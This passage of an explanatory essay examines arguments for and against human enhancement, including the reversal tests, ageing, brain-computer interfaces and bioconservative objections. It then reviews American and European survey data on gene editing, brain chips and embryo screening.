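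Another explanation is that the change would be too disruptive. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cause more disruption than it is worth. A more intelligent population might need new school curricula, and ordinary parents might struggle with exceptionally clever children. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption would be temporary and the benefits permanent. They admit that weighing the two involves intuition, which could again be biased, so they add a second test to address this.

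In the double reversal test, a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and almost everyone would want to use it. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Here is how it would work with a loss of five points:

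| Situation | Effect of chemical | Effect of therapy | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chemical present, therapy used | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Chemical gone | 0 | +5 | 105 |
| Therapy used with no accident | 0 | +5 | 105 |

It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to keep the average IQ at 100. So people seem to accept that an average of 105 is better, and they could reach that average today by using the therapy without the accident. This judgment already accounts for transition costs and risks, because schools would face the same cleverer children either way.

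An opponent could object that poisoning the water is wrong simply because poisoning people is wrong. Bostrom and Ord concede that the two cases may differ here, and they limit their conclusion to consequences. But the example is easy to change so that nobody poisons anyone. If the chemical might either disappear or linger, and nobody could affect which, anyone who would be glad if it disappeared seems to think that the higher average is better.

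The simple reversal test shifts the burden of proof to people who oppose change in both directions, but it does not prove that enhancement would be good. Some opponents can meet that burden. For example, making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the trouble of changing clothes, buildings and vehicles. Sandel, who wants parents to accept children as gifts, seems to think parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now, so Bostrom and Ord concede he may pass the test. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlook one way of meeting the burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

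The double reversal test goes further by giving a positive reason to think that the consequences would be good, unless someone finds a relevant difference between the two cases. Neither test counts against the view that editing embryos is wrong whatever the consequences.

Bostrom and Ord note that the simple test is also weaker for radical enhancement than for small improvements. Someone who thinks that gaining or losing five points would be bad has to believe in a peak within five points of the present average. Someone who thinks the same about 100 points only has to believe in a peak within 100 points, which is not much of a coincidence. This person could favour the first five points and still oppose radical enhancement.

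Bostrom and Ord can extend their argument to larger changes by repeating the story of the chemical. Each accident leads to another therapy, and each time the chemical clears, the average rises again. After 20 rounds of five points each, the average IQ would be 200. An opponent of radical enhancement has to say at which round people should start preferring the brain damage to a higher average. That is awkward to do, but people's intuitions about a society with an average IQ of 200 may not be reliable.

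### Ageing as a harm

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) argues against ageing through a story. A dragon demands human victims, always the old, and the number eventually reaches 100,000 a day. The king builds a railway to deliver them. His scholars dismiss the idea that anyone could kill the dragon, until engineers design a missile that might. The missile works, and the king is overcome with grief because they could have started years earlier.

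The dragon stands for ageing, and its final demand is close to the 70 deaths a minute that Bostrom attributes to ageing in real life. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people in the story have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon.
2. Humanity's situation with ageing is closely analogous to theirs.
3. So humanity has compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing.

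He wants people to have more healthy years, and agrees that extra years of sickness would be pointless. He estimates that delaying a cure by one year would kill more people than live in Canada. If overpopulation became a problem, people could have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently or eventually settle in space.

Almost nobody would reject the first premise, so the argument depends on the analogy between the dragon and ageing. The dragon is an outside attacker that eats people who are still vigorous, whereas ageing is part of how human bodies work, and some philosophers think a limited life is better. The king's adviser on morality defends this view in the story, using phrases that Bostrom copied mostly verbatim from real writers such as Kass. Nobody answers the adviser's argument. The crowd instead sides with a small boy who cries that the dragon took his grandmother,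 which is effective storytelling but doesn't show that the adviser is wrong.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people should embrace their mortality. As Blackford recounts, Niko Kolodny responds that even if an endless life would not be a human one, people might reasonably prefer it. Ending ageing would also not make anyone immortal. People would still die in accidents, so even with a life expectancy of 1,000 years they could embrace their mortality.

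The reversal test is a more direct reply. In *Beyond Therapy*, Bush's bioethics council worried that very long lives might be worth less, and asked whether people should then undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour this even if it were possible. Bostrom and Ord think the council therefore has to explain why the present maximum lifespan should be the best one. This is a strong challenge to anyone who opposes a few more healthy years. It is a much weaker one to someone who would welcome 100 healthy years but not 1,000, because that change is so large.

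### Merging with machines

Some supporters of brain-computer interfaces say that healthy people will need them to keep up with AI. Elon Musk has long given this as a reason for founding Neuralink. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in favour of merging with machines in a 2017 blog post and has since co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. Both men have a financial interest in AI and in brain-computer interfaces.

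*Yes, we can! But should we?* (Fekete, 2026) gives a more detailed argument. Fekete is the chief science officer of brain.space, which develops technology for measuring and modelling brain activity. The company does not currently offer devices that stimulate the brain, but it could benefit if more people wanted brain enhancement.

Fekete's argument begins with the difference between having a result and being able to produce it. A mathematician who gets a proof from an AI system doesn't necessarily understand it. As the systems improve, people will be tempted to leave more to them, including decisions about what is worth attempting. People could then be at the mercy of powers they don't understand, or they could stop AI from developing further. Fekete thinks the only way to avoid both may be to enlarge human capacities, with devices that measure and steer brain activity, and perhaps one day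 by adding neurons. People with greater abilities could invent better ways to increase them, so human development might accelerate too. Fekete concludes that people have an obligation to pursue enhancement and make it accessible, but that nobody should have to use it.

Fekete would change the brain itself, whereas Musk wants to connect it to computers. Fekete argues that better access to another intelligence does not by itself extend one's own. If that is right, a faster link to an AI system could leave the user just as dependent on that system.

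Both versions face the difficulty that enhancement is progressing more slowly than AI. After two decades of trials, implants still can't match a healthy person's voice and hands, while AI systems improve every few months. Fekete accepts that current methods fall far short of what the argument requires. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to start sooner, as it was with the dragon. But it is also a reason to slow AI down, which would give people more time whether or not enhancement ever works. To show that people must merge, supporters would have to show that slowing AI is impossible or undesirable. Fekete says little about this, except that accepting human limits while machines keep improving is a poor idea of progress.

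Fekete describes two ways that merging could also undermine the freedom it is supposed to protect. If competitors can buy better concentration or powers of persuasion, people who refuse to do the same may be within their legal rights but at a disadvantage. The companies that make the devices would also decide what the devices are designed to achieve, and they might prefer customers who keep coming back to customers who are satisfied and leave. Fekete proposes regulating what companies and employers do, for example by requiring evidence that a device has the effect its maker claims, while leaving adults free to choose what kind of mind they want. Fekete admits that competition will make it difficult to keep that choice free.

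## What is the case against it?

Suppose an embryo edit for higher intelligence had no side effects and was free to any parent. Some objections to enhancement would disappear because they are contingent on poor safety or unfair access, while principled objections would remain. Someone who says editing is too dangerous may be a transhumanist waiting for better tools, but someone who would object even to a safe, free edit has a deeper disagreement with transhumanists.

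Opponents often raise practical objections, about safety and unequal access, together with objections to enhancement itself. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, separates the two by supposing that each enhancement is safe and available to everyone, then asking what still troubles people.

### Risk, consent and cost

Safety is the most common contingent objection. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), Kass argues that any attempt to clone a human being would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child, so nobody can ethically find out whether human cloning works. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, and no child could agree to those odds. The same reasoning applies to editing embryos. Research on animals and on embryos in the laboratory can reduce the risk, but some child has to be the first, and that child's descendants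 could inherit any mistake.

Kass rejects as too clever the argument that cloning can't harm a child who would otherwise not exist. He says a father who knowingly passes on the AIDS virus at conception clearly wrongs his child, even though the child owes its existence to the same act. Kass's argument is easier to make against embryo editing than against cloning. An edited embryo would arguably have become the same child without the edit, so a bad edit leaves that child worse off.

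A better reply is that parents and doctors often take risks on behalf of children who cannot consent, and that the first IVF births were experiments too. Taking such risks is reasonable when the child can expect to gain more than it risks. An embryo with a fatal disease has much to gain, while a healthy embryo might gain only three IQ points. Much better evidence of safety could change that balance.

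Unequal access is the other main contingent objection. Sandel describes the fear that enhanced and unenhanced people would form two classes and, if the changes were heritable, eventually two subspecies. *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama, 2004) adds that people in the poorest countries would probably have no access to enhancement.

A related worry is that parents could enter an arms race. When some children are made taller, others become shorter by comparison, so their parents seek treatment too. The families all pay for treatment, but the children lose any advantage once the others catch up. A similar market already exists for growth hormone. Sandel reports that by 1996, 40% of American prescriptions for it went to children whose shortness had no medical cause.

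Sandel thinks governments could deal with both problems by subsidising the treatment for the poor, taxing parents who buy extra height, and compensating the children who fall behind. But a government that subsidises embryo editing for its own citizens has little reason to pay for it abroad, so the gap between countries would be much harder to close. The objection could therefore hold for a very long time, even though it is contingent.

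### A child whom someone else designed

Kass's worry about consent has a second part, which perfect safety would not remove. He doubts that cloned children would be independent enough to give meaningful consent even as adults, because they would know that they were someone's project. Habermas built a whole argument on a similar thought in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). It runs roughly like this:

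1. To live as free and equal members of a moral community, people must each be able to see themselves as the author of their own life, and to see others the same way.
2. Someone whose traits another person chose would have to share the authorship with the designer.
3. The designer acts on the child, and the child can never act on the designer in the same way, so the two don't stand as equals.
4. So choosing a child's traits damages both freedom and equality, unless the designer can assume that the child would have consented.

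Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* traces the first premise to Habermas's general theory of how people reason together. The exception in the conclusion covers medical treatment, because almost anyone would agree to be spared a terrible disease. According to Levy's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

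Habermas had long held that philosophers in a pluralist society should not tell people how to live. He made an exception here because he thinks morality itself depends on how human beings understand their species. German history is also part of the background. In *Habermas on the Human Future*, Rorty (2004) describes him as one of the most prominent people reminding Germans of their country's past errors with eugenics.

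Sandel also opposes designer children, but he rejects the argument from the child's autonomy for two reasons. First, nobody chooses their own genes, and chance sets the traits of a child who isn't designed. Second, concern for a child's autonomy cannot explain why people are also uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

Habermas's supporters can reply to the first point that a lottery has no intentions, whereas a designed child has to live with somebody else's. Parents also have intentions when they send a child to piano lessons, but the child can argue with them, refuse to practise and give up the piano at 18, whereas nobody can argue with a genetic edit. The contrast is real but overstated, since hardly anyone can completely undo their early upbringing.

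The objection is stronger for some traits than for others. An edit that gave a child perfect pitch and little else would push the child towards music, whereas higher general intelligence would help with almost any life the child chose. In an early defence of what he called liberal eugenics, Agar would have let parents improve a child's capacities as long as they didn't bias the child's choice of life. An edit for intelligence probably passes that test, so Habermas would have to show that even a very general advantage makes someone less the author of their life. That seems hard to show, especially for a gain of only a few IQ points.

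### Human nature and equal rights

Fukuyama also fears for equality, but his argument rests on human nature. He says equal rights depend on an essence that all humans share, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. The United States fought its most serious political battles over who counted as fully human, and in 1776 women and black people did not. Those groups were eventually included because they share this essence, which transhumanists want to change. If they succeed, nobody knows what rights enhanced people will claim, or what rights will be left for everyone else. Free access to enhancement would reduce this problem, but some people would refuse it on principle and would still need protection.

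Fukuyama's case against enhancement does not rest on religion. In Beliefnet's *Sorry Our Souls Just Died* (2002), he reads Aldous Huxley and C. S. Lewis as holding that human nature helps define right and wrong. The people in *Brave New World* are healthy and happy, but he thinks they have lost something more important.

It is hard to say what that something is. According to a review in The Christian Century, Fukuyama's "Factor X" consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer agrees that rights need such a foundation but finds this one thin. Fukuyama concedes that there is no simple answer to what Factor X is.

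Fukuyama also faces a dilemma. If Factor X survives today's large differences in intelligence between people, it would probably survive greater intelligence too. If enhancement could destroy it, today's differences might already threaten equal rights. Bostrom takes the first option when he replies that posthumans could have dignity too. But even if Fukuyama is wrong about a human essence, he may be right about the politics, because people might not treat others as equals once they had much less in common with them.

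Fukuyama's other argument is that good and bad traits are linked. People who never felt aggression couldn't defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Changing one trait changes the others, and he thinks nobody will ever be able to predict how. This objection is about side effects, so it could stop applying if he is wrong and they become predictable. It is a good reason to be careful about editing temperament, but it has little force against, say, lowering the risk of heart disease.

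### Disability and the memory of eugenics

People who distrust talk of human nature often have other reasons to oppose enhancement. Disability scholars such as Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist, originally argued against prenatal testing. Asch argued that parents who reject an embryo or fetus because of a disability let one trait stand for the whole person. These scholars also point out that much of the disadvantage of being disabled comes from stairs, schools and employers, which society could change instead.

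The critique extends to intelligence. Sandel quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying he would call real stupidity a disease. Watson wanted to "get rid of that" to help the lowest 10%.

Supporters of enhancement can reply that preventing a condition need not insult the people who have it. Pregnant women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and few people think this expresses contempt for anyone. That is a fair answer to the charge of insult, but enhancement would also change what counts as normal. If most children had an IQ of 130 on today's scale, schools and employers would adjust to them, and someone with an IQ of 100 could become disabled even though their own abilities had not changed. Making enhancement free for future children would not help people who were already alive.

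Eugenics comes up in nearly every argument about designing children. Supporters of enhancement usually say it was wrong because governments coerced people, sterilising them against their will. Sandel disagrees, and compares two sperm banks. Robert Graham, an American philanthropist, opened one in 1980 to improve humanity's "germ plasm" with sperm from Nobel laureates. The other, California Cryobank, has no such mission. It accepts fewer than 5% of applicants, and its ideal donor is a six-foot graduate with blond hair and dimples, because that is what its customers want. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by Graham's bank should be equally troubled by Cryobank, since both turn children into products of deliberate design.

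The comparison could also lead someone who sees nothing wrong with Cryobank's customers to decide that Graham's bank was merely ridiculous. Neither bank forced anyone, which makes both very different from forced sterilisation. Watson's remark does suggest that contempt for the "unfit" can survive without coercion, and that is worth watching for. But Sandel needs a further argument to show that design is wrong in itself.

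### Giftedness and mastery

Sandel's own objection is to the attitude behind enhancement, which he calls a drive to mastery. He argues roughly as follows:

1. People's talents, and their children's traits, are not wholly their own doing. They are in part gifts, whether from God, nature or luck.
2. Seeing them as gifts keeps people humble, limits what they can blame themselves and others for, and gives the successful a reason to share.
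3. Enhancement expresses the wish to control these things, and makes it stronger.
4. So enhancement threatens humility, a bearable level of responsibility, and solidarity, even when it is safe, voluntary and open to everyone.

Parenthood is Sandel's main example of humility. Parents can't choose the child they get, and this teaches them what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel doesn't object to medicine, which he thinks lets a child's natural capacities flourish. On responsibility, he imagines that a basketball coach who can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place could also blame the player for being too short once enhancement is available.

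He explains solidarity through insurance. People pool their risks because they don't know who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict everyone's health, the healthy would leave the pool and premiums would soar for the rest. Similarly, successful people have a reason to help others as long as they know their talents were partly luck. If they had chosen their talents, they might think they deserved everything they earned.

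A problem with this argument is that the parents, not the child, choose to edit the embryo. A child whose parents paid for a higher IQ is still lucky, and has done no more to earn it than a child who was born clever. So the point about solidarity applies better to adults who enhance themselves. Sandel also admits that the danger is speculative.

The point about humility is stronger, but it either applies to ordinary education too or fails to rule out some edits. Ambitious parents already hire tutors and tennis coaches, and defenders of enhancement say that editing is no different. Sandel accepts the similarity and condemns the pressure on children in both cases. This is consistent, but he objects to excess, not to education itself, and a relaxed parent who wanted one modest edit and would love the child either way might not be guilty of excess.

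Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, imagine an enhancement that gives people more of the qualities bioconservatives admire, such as wisdom, humility and an appreciation of life as a gift. If Sandel would welcome it, he doesn't oppose enhancement as such, and if he would refuse it, the loss of those qualities can't be his whole reason for opposing enhancement. Sandel could reply that trying to engineer humility is itself a form of mastery and would probably defeat its own purpose. That seems true of some people who would want such an enhancement, but hardly of all of them.

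### Repugnance

Most of these writers give reasons, but many people simply find the idea of designing a child revolting. Kass thinks that this reaction can itself be good evidence:

1. Some acts, such as incest between consenting adults or eating human flesh, are wrong although nobody can fully explain why.
2. So people don't need a complete explanation before they trust their horror at an act.
3. Widespread horror is therefore some evidence that an act is wrong, and those who want to dismiss it have to make the case.
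4. People are widely horrified by human cloning.
5. So the supporters of cloning carry the burden of proof.

Kass was writing about cloning, but he also finds it "deeply disquieting" to see children as products that genetic engineers can perfect. When he calls cloning a pollution of human begetting, he appeals to purity, one of the kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. He also gives reasons besides disgust, chiefly that cloning turns having children into manufacturing them.

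Critics call this argument "the yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports that some dismiss it as anti-intellectual. Roache and Savulescu take it more seriously, but they object that people's intuitions differ, with supporters of enhancement not sharing the horror, and that intuitions change. In the 1970s the physician Raymond Vande Wiele objected to IVF so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but by 1983 he was co-directing an IVF clinic.

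Kass has also noticed that familiarity makes people more accepting of new technologies, and complains that films and jokes have done this for cloning. Roache and Steve Clarke have argued that governments could use this effect by introducing new technologies in ways that win over people who dislike them at first. But if familiarity makes people accept a technology whether or not it is wrong, their eventual acceptance is no better evidence of whether it is wrong than their initial disgust was.

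Roache and Savulescu conclude that people need some standard for judging an intuition other than the intuition itself. One method is to compare it with their other moral judgments, principles and observations, and to revise whichever fits worst. An intuition counts for more if it survives this. Horror at rape survives easily, because the victim suffers terribly. Most of the horror at IVF faded when the children turned out to be ordinary and loved by their parents. Disgust at the perfect embryo edit might or might not survive, but someone who feels it has to look for the reason behind it. If people still can't find one after decades of looking, the feeling should count for less, though Kass is right that failing to find a reason at once doesn't make it worthless.

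### The worth of a finite life

Kass relies much less on disgust when he writes about lifespan. In First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, he sets aside overcrowding and the cost of treatment, and argues that living much longer would be bad even for the person who got to do it. He thinks that mortality has four benefits:

- **Interest.** A professional tennis player would not enjoy 25% more tennis by 25%, and someone who had already been a president or a chief executive for decades might run out of things to want.
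- **Seriousness.** People try to do something worthwhile because they know that time is short. Homer's gods have for ever, and they are frivolous.
- **Beauty and love.** People treasure flowers, and one another, partly because they will not last.
- **Virtue.** Only someone who can die can give up their life for another person or a cause.

He also thinks that people who want to live for ever really long for wisdom, wholeness or God, which more years of ordinary life would not supply.

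Kass grants that the joys of learning and of the best friendships might keep growing without limit. That is a large concession, because those joys are among many people's main reasons for wanting more time. The point about virtue is not convincing either. Someone who no longer aged could still drown while rescuing a child, and would be giving up centuries instead of decades. People who got bored could stop taking the treatment.

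Kass argues that death would be harder to accept if people stayed vigorous until the end, and quotes Montaigne, who found that illness gradually loosened his attachment to life. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) agrees, and adds that once death from old age was no longer inevitable, keeping to a natural lifespan would need a "pro-death act of will" that hardly anyone could manage. So even if Kass is right that mortality is good for people, they may not be able to choose it.

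Kass's argument about generations is harder to dismiss. He says that most people eventually stop seeing the world with fresh eyes, and that children renew it, but only if their elders make way for them. Fairer access would make this harm to society worse, because the more people lived for centuries, the less room there would be for newcomers. Nobody knows whether minds grow stale because of experience or because brains age, and how bad the harm would be depends on which it is.

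### Accepting some enhancement but not radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind. His objection in *Humanity's End* (2010) is based on what people value, rather than on Kass's reverence for nature. Human beings care about particular friendships, sports, jokes and works of art partly because of the kind of creatures they are. Agar argues that experiences rightly valued by one species may have no value for another. So radically enhanced people could lose what made their lives worth living, and their new pleasures might have no value to them as they were before enhancement.

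This objection doesn't depend on safety or price, and it explains why someone might welcome an extra ten IQ points but refuse an extra thousand. Bostrom's usual reply is that people could change gradually and keep their attachments along the way. But a series of small changes, each of which seemed fine at the time, can turn a person into someone they would never have agreed to become.

The objection has to take a different form for the parent with the embryo, because a child radically enhanced from the start would have no ordinary human attachments to lose. The loss would fall mainly on the parents, who might be able to share very little with their child.

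### The religious case

Many religious opponents of enhancement believe that God made human beings in his image, so human nature is something to receive and care for. On this view, people who think their talents are entirely their own work have confused their role with God's. *Dignitas Personae*, a Catholic instruction issued in 2008, says that genetic interventions should seek to restore a patient's normal genetic make-up or counter the damage from genetic anomalies, and it rejects genetic engineering for purposes other than medical treatment.

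Other Christians accept more enhancement. Dartmouth Apologia's *Transhumanism and the Human Spirit*, which quotes that passage, favours technology that improves long-term health, learning and creativity, provided it helps people become more fully what God made them. It rejects transhumanism for treating humanity as a shell to throw away. It also agrees with Kass about death, citing Jesus's teaching that the greatest love is to lay down one's life for one's friends.

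Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The National Catholic Bioethics Center writes in *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* that the encyclical continues a recent trend of warnings about the serious dangers of transhumanism and posthumanism. But most of the encyclical deals with the risks of AI, and the pope insists that the Church does not oppose technological progress. The older instruction is therefore a better guide to Church teaching on embryo editing.

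People who don't believe in a creator have no reason to accept the religious premise, though some of its conclusions overlap with Sandel's. Believers disagree about what the premise implies. If God gave people the ability to heal and invent, using it may be part of caring for the gift. Kass, who is Jewish, regrets that Jewish commentators in America nearly always side with longer life and medical progress. An Orthodox rabbi told a national commission that Jewish law permitted cloning a husband or wife to give an infertile couple a child. At a meeting in 2000, Kass asked a professor from a leading rabbinical seminary whether he objected to pursuing immortality through medicine, and the professor replied that it would be entirely welcome in Judaism.

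## How do the public, philosophers and lawmakers divide?

Kass met rabbis who welcomed the pursuit of much longer lives, but in American surveys religious people tend to be warier of enhancement than others. Surveys also give researchers a baseline for chatbots, whose answers have to be compared with somebody's before they can be said to lean towards transhumanism or bioconservatism. If a chatbot tells a parent that editing an embryo for intelligence would be wrong, it agrees with most Americans and with the law in many countries, though perhaps not with most philosophers.

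### What Americans accept, and for what purpose

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about enhancement several times since 2013. In spring 2018 it asked 2,537 adults whether changing a baby's genes for various purposes would be an appropriate use of medical technology or would take it too far. In November 2021 it asked 10,260 adults whether the widespread use of gene editing or brain chips would be a good or bad idea for society, with "not sure" as a third answer. It asked about longer lives differently, offering "excited", "concerned" or equally both as answers. The 2021 results below come from Pew's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022) and *AI and Human Enhancement*.

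| Year | What people were judging | For | Against | Unsure or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Editing to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 72% | 27% | not offered |
| 2018 | Editing to reduce the risk of serious disease over a lifetime | 60% | 38% | not offered |
| 2018 | Editing to make a baby more intelligent | 19% | 80% | not offered |
| 2021 | Widespread editing of babies to reduce disease risk greatly | 30% | 30% | 39% |
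| 2021 | Widespread brain chips for faster, more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% |
| 2021 | Slower ageing, with average lives decades longer | 41% | 29% | 30% |

About three times as many people accepted gene editing to lower the risk of disease as to raise intelligence. The public seems to care a great deal about the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which Bostrom and Roache play down.

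The apparent halving of support for editing against disease between 2018 and 2021 is probably an effect of the questions. The 2021 question let people say they weren't sure. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because without those people the 2021 respondents split evenly, compared with about 61% to 39% in 2018. People may also be readier to call a use appropriate than to want it everywhere. Answers hardly changed when Pew asked about respondents' own babies. In 2021, 48% wanted this kind of editing and 49% did not. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* reported 48% and 50% in 2016, from a survey of 4,726 adults.

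For brain chips, the method matters as well as the purpose. In 2021, 47% of Americans said they would be excited if some people could "far more quickly and accurately process information", when the question did not mention how. When Pew described a surgically implanted brain chip that would do this, only 13% thought it a good idea for society, and 78% would not want one themselves. But 77% favoured chips that would let paralysed people move more. Many Americans therefore like the idea of faster thinking, but most don't want surgery on a healthy brain to achieve it, even though they accept such surgery for paralysed patients.

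Opinion on longer lives also depends on whose lives are extended. The 41% who were excited in 2021 were reacting to a longer average lifespan. In 2013, Pew asked people whether they would personally want treatments that let them live to at least 120, and 38% said yes while 56% said no.

Few of these questions separate moderate from radical enhancement. The best evidence is from 2016, when Pew asked about synthetic blood that would make healthy people faster and stronger. 47% called it appropriate if it helped people reach their own peak, but only 28% did if it raised their speed and strength "far above that of any human known to date". Many people seem to share Agar's view that the size of an enhancement matters, at least when the product is hypothetical.

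### Religion and familiarity

Pew measures religious commitment by how often people pray and attend services, and how important religion is to them. In 2021, 14% of highly committed people thought editing babies' genes to protect them from disease was a good idea for society, and 46% thought it was a bad one. Among people with low commitment, the figures were 43% and 20%. Men and women differed much less, with men slightly in favour and women slightly against.

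The religious gap remained in the 2016 data after Pew adjusted for age, education, gender and race. Some respondents said that editing interferes with God's plan, and some compared brain chips to the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. But in 2013, religion made less difference to people's views on longer lives.

Many of these opinions could change. Only 8% of Americans in 2021 had heard a lot about editing babies to prevent disease, and people who had heard of it were more favourable, perhaps because people who like new technology read more about it. Opinion on IVF shifted quickly. According to BioEdge (2025), most Americans objected to it in a 1969 Harris poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. A healthy, well-publicised edited child might similarly raise support for editing, and an injured one could reduce it.

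### What people said in 2025 and 2026

In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) used an experiment on 5,556 American adults in October 2025 to test how a technology's purpose affects willingness to adopt it. Each person read about one technology, whose features the researchers varied at random. It improved skin, resistance to lung infections, or memory and concentration. It was an implant, a genetic edit that affected only the user, or a genetic edit that future generations would inherit. It carried a 1% chance of either mild or severe side effects, and was described as either restoring a normal level of function or going beyond it. The researchers then asked, "If you could obtain this technology today, would you adopt it?"

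About 53% said yes. Describing the technology as an enhancement lowered this by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as making the side effects severe did. This effect of purpose is far smaller than the 41-point gap between disease and intelligence in Pew's 2018 results. One reason may be that these people were deciding for themselves instead of for a baby. Another may be that each of them saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

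In the scenarios about health and mental performance, the researchers asked people who said no whether a larger benefit, such as more years of healthy life or a higher salary, would change their minds. About 28% of everyone in those scenarios would refuse whatever the benefit, including 32% of those asked about an enhancement and 22% of those asked about restoring normal function. These refusals look more like Sandel's kind of objection than a worry about safety, though someone who simply distrusts the technology might give the same answer.

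However, only 6% favoured a complete ban on the technology. About 44% wanted it to be legal under strict control, and 32% wanted moderate regulation. Even most of those who would never use it did not want to forbid it. These answers don't fully match either camp, because strict control is a form of restraint but few people wanted a ban.

Many Europeans also support some embryo editing. For Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 in February 2026. It asked whether they supported editing embryos for use in pregnancy to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition such as cystic fibrosis. Support was 55% in the Netherlands, 53% in Spain, 52% in Britain and 46% in Italy. Only 16% of British respondents were opposed. For a common, manageable condition such as asthma, support fell to between 37% and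 45%.

The trust, a British charity that wants people with infertility or genetic conditions to have more choices, called the support "heartening". But its survey did not ask about intelligence, so it measures only support for preventing disease. A bioconservative could also support that, as Habermas does for very serious defects. The answers suggest that many people respond to the benefit without thinking much about how to achieve it. Respondents were slightly more willing to support editing embryos for use in pregnancy to prevent severe disease than editing them for research, even though the research would have to come first.

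People support choosing among embryos more than Pew's respondents supported editing for intelligence. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes a study of 1,467 Americans and 623 people in China, led by Edmond Awad with Savulescu as senior author. About half of the Americans said which tests they would want. Of these, 79% would test for heart disease, 65% for low IQ, 58% for antisocial behaviour and 55% for impaired vision.

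The other Americans received genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, compared with 32 points for a raised chance of low IQ and only 19 for impaired vision. The Chinese results had the same pattern. So people who hesitate to ask for a prediction about IQ may still act on it, which supports Savulescu's view that the label "medical" matters less than the effect on a child's life. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the scenarios made the predictions look more reliable than they are.

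Fertility specialists are much more sceptical of polygenic embryo screening than the public is. Harvard Medical School researchers found that three in four American adults supported using polygenic scores to estimate an embryo's risk of conditions such as diabetes and depression. *Survey of U.S. reproductive medicine clinicians' attitudes on polygenic embryo screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2025) found that 12% of 152 fertility specialists approved, 46% disapproved and 42% were uncertain. A majority thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The specialists may know more about how weak the predictions are, in which case their disapproval could fade as the scores improve.

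### How the wording changes the answer

Opponents of embryo screening can also cite a majority. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), from a conservative think tank critical of the practice, reports that four in five voters have at least some concerns about its future. Since three in four people support screening for disease, many must both support it and have concerns. People will usually report some concerns when asked about them, just as they will usually support screening when asked about preventing depression.

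Pew Research Center's largest survey on gene editing, *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020), led to an open dispute about wording. Interviewers questioned people in 20 countries between October 2019 and March 2020. They asked about scientific research on gene editing "to change people's genetic characteristics", and a median of 63% across the countries called this a misuse of technology. They later asked about changing a baby's genetic characteristics to treat a serious disease "the baby would have at birth", and a median of 69% called this appropriate. A median of 82% said changing these characteristics to make a baby more intelligent would be a misuse.

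The Center for Genetics and Society, a California organisation that opposes heritable editing, attacked the survey in Center for Genetics and Society's *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies*. It made three main complaints:

- The 63% and the 69% contradict each other.
- The question about disease refers to a baby when the editing would be done to an embryo. People may have imagined treating a sick child with somatic editing.
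- Pew did not mention embryo testing, which usually lets parents avoid a disease without editing.

The first complaint is the weakest. In a country with both median results, at least 32% of people (63 + 69 − 100) would have given both answers, but the two answers need not conflict. Someone who hears only about changing "genetic characteristics" may think of designer babies, while the later question gives a purpose most people find sympathetic.

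The complaint about babies and embryos is more serious, because it leaves unclear what people approved of. A little evidence suggests that mentioning embryos would not have changed much. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Does "the Public" Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* describes a study of whether people approved of editing humans to resist HIV. In four countries the researchers did not mention embryos. In a fifth they added a sentence saying that the resistance would be created in the embryo, and people there approved as well. But comparing different countries is a poor test, and the participants were online workers who earned about a dollar. The complaint about embryo testing seems logically right to me, but nobody has shown how much support would fall if people knew about that alternative.

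Wording affects newer surveys too. In the study of American and Chinese adults, 61% of the Americans were open to testing embryos for non-medical traits, a higher share than in earlier studies. The researchers think this may be largely because they asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier studies asked about selecting high IQ. A couple with two embryos would choose the same one for either purpose.

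People can also change a result when they repeat it. ISAAA's *Biotech Research Perceived With Caution Globally* (2020), a biotechnology organisation's summary of the Pew survey, drops the word "research" and gives the 63% as the share who call gene editing itself a misuse. Christians in many countries were more cautious than non-religious people, but Christianity Today's *Engineered in His Image?* (2020) reports that the gap was widest in the United States.

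### What philosophers think

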